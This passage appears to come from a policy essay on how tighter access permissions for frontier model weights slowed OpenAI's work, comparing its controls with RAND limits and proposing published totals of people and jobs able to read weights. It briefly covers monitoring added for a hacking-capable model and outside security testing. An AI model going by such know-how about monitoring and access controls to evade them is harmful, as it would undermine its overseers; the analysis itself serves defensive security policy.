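It is hard to tell how much of the delay tighter permissions caused. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments, test its defences and extend its monitoring, and it held back the largest run partly to gather evidence about how the model behaved. Much of the delay also came from changing systems already in use, and a developer that designed the same controls into a new cluster would avoid some of that work. The episode is good evidence that late, hurried repairs cause long delays, but we can learn little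 from it about how much narrow permissions slow everyday work.

The best reply to the objection is that a developer doesn't have to treat every model alike. OpenAI applies its strictest rules to Astra and to work on cybersecurity, and it moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. RAND's research rules likewise concentrate on large trained models and leave out research on smaller ones. In the earlier illustration, only 200 of 4,000 daily jobs needed frontier weights. If strict controls took half an hour of staff time per job, applying them to every job would take 2,000 hours a day, compared with 100 hours for those 200 jobs alone.

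This works only if the developer knows which models are sensitive. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and then added monitoring for every use of the model with tools. Work before that date had run under weaker rules. RAND suggests applying the stricter measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. That slows early research on a new model, but the developer can relax the rules if the tests find little danger.

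### Figures that would allow a comparison

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of people or jobs that can read frontier weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is near RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people or far above them, or whether access narrowed between 2024 and 2026.

The accounts don't include an independent audit of these permissions either. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a leading security consultancy had tested its research environment, but it didn't name the firm or publish the results in that account. Later work by METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to value outside scrutiny. But a test of that kind is meant to find ways to break in, and an auditor would also need to examine the access that people and programs already have, including permissions they never use.

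Developers could reasonably keep many details private, and RAND recommends treating parts of the security system as sensitive at level 4. But publishing a few totals would give an attacker little help, and an auditor could check them in confidence. The most useful totals would be how many people can read frontier weights, how many jobs a day have that permission, how many of those jobs use it, and how much data they can send out.

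The definitions would need care, because if 4,000 jobs share one service account, a company could truthfully report that only one software identity can read its weights.
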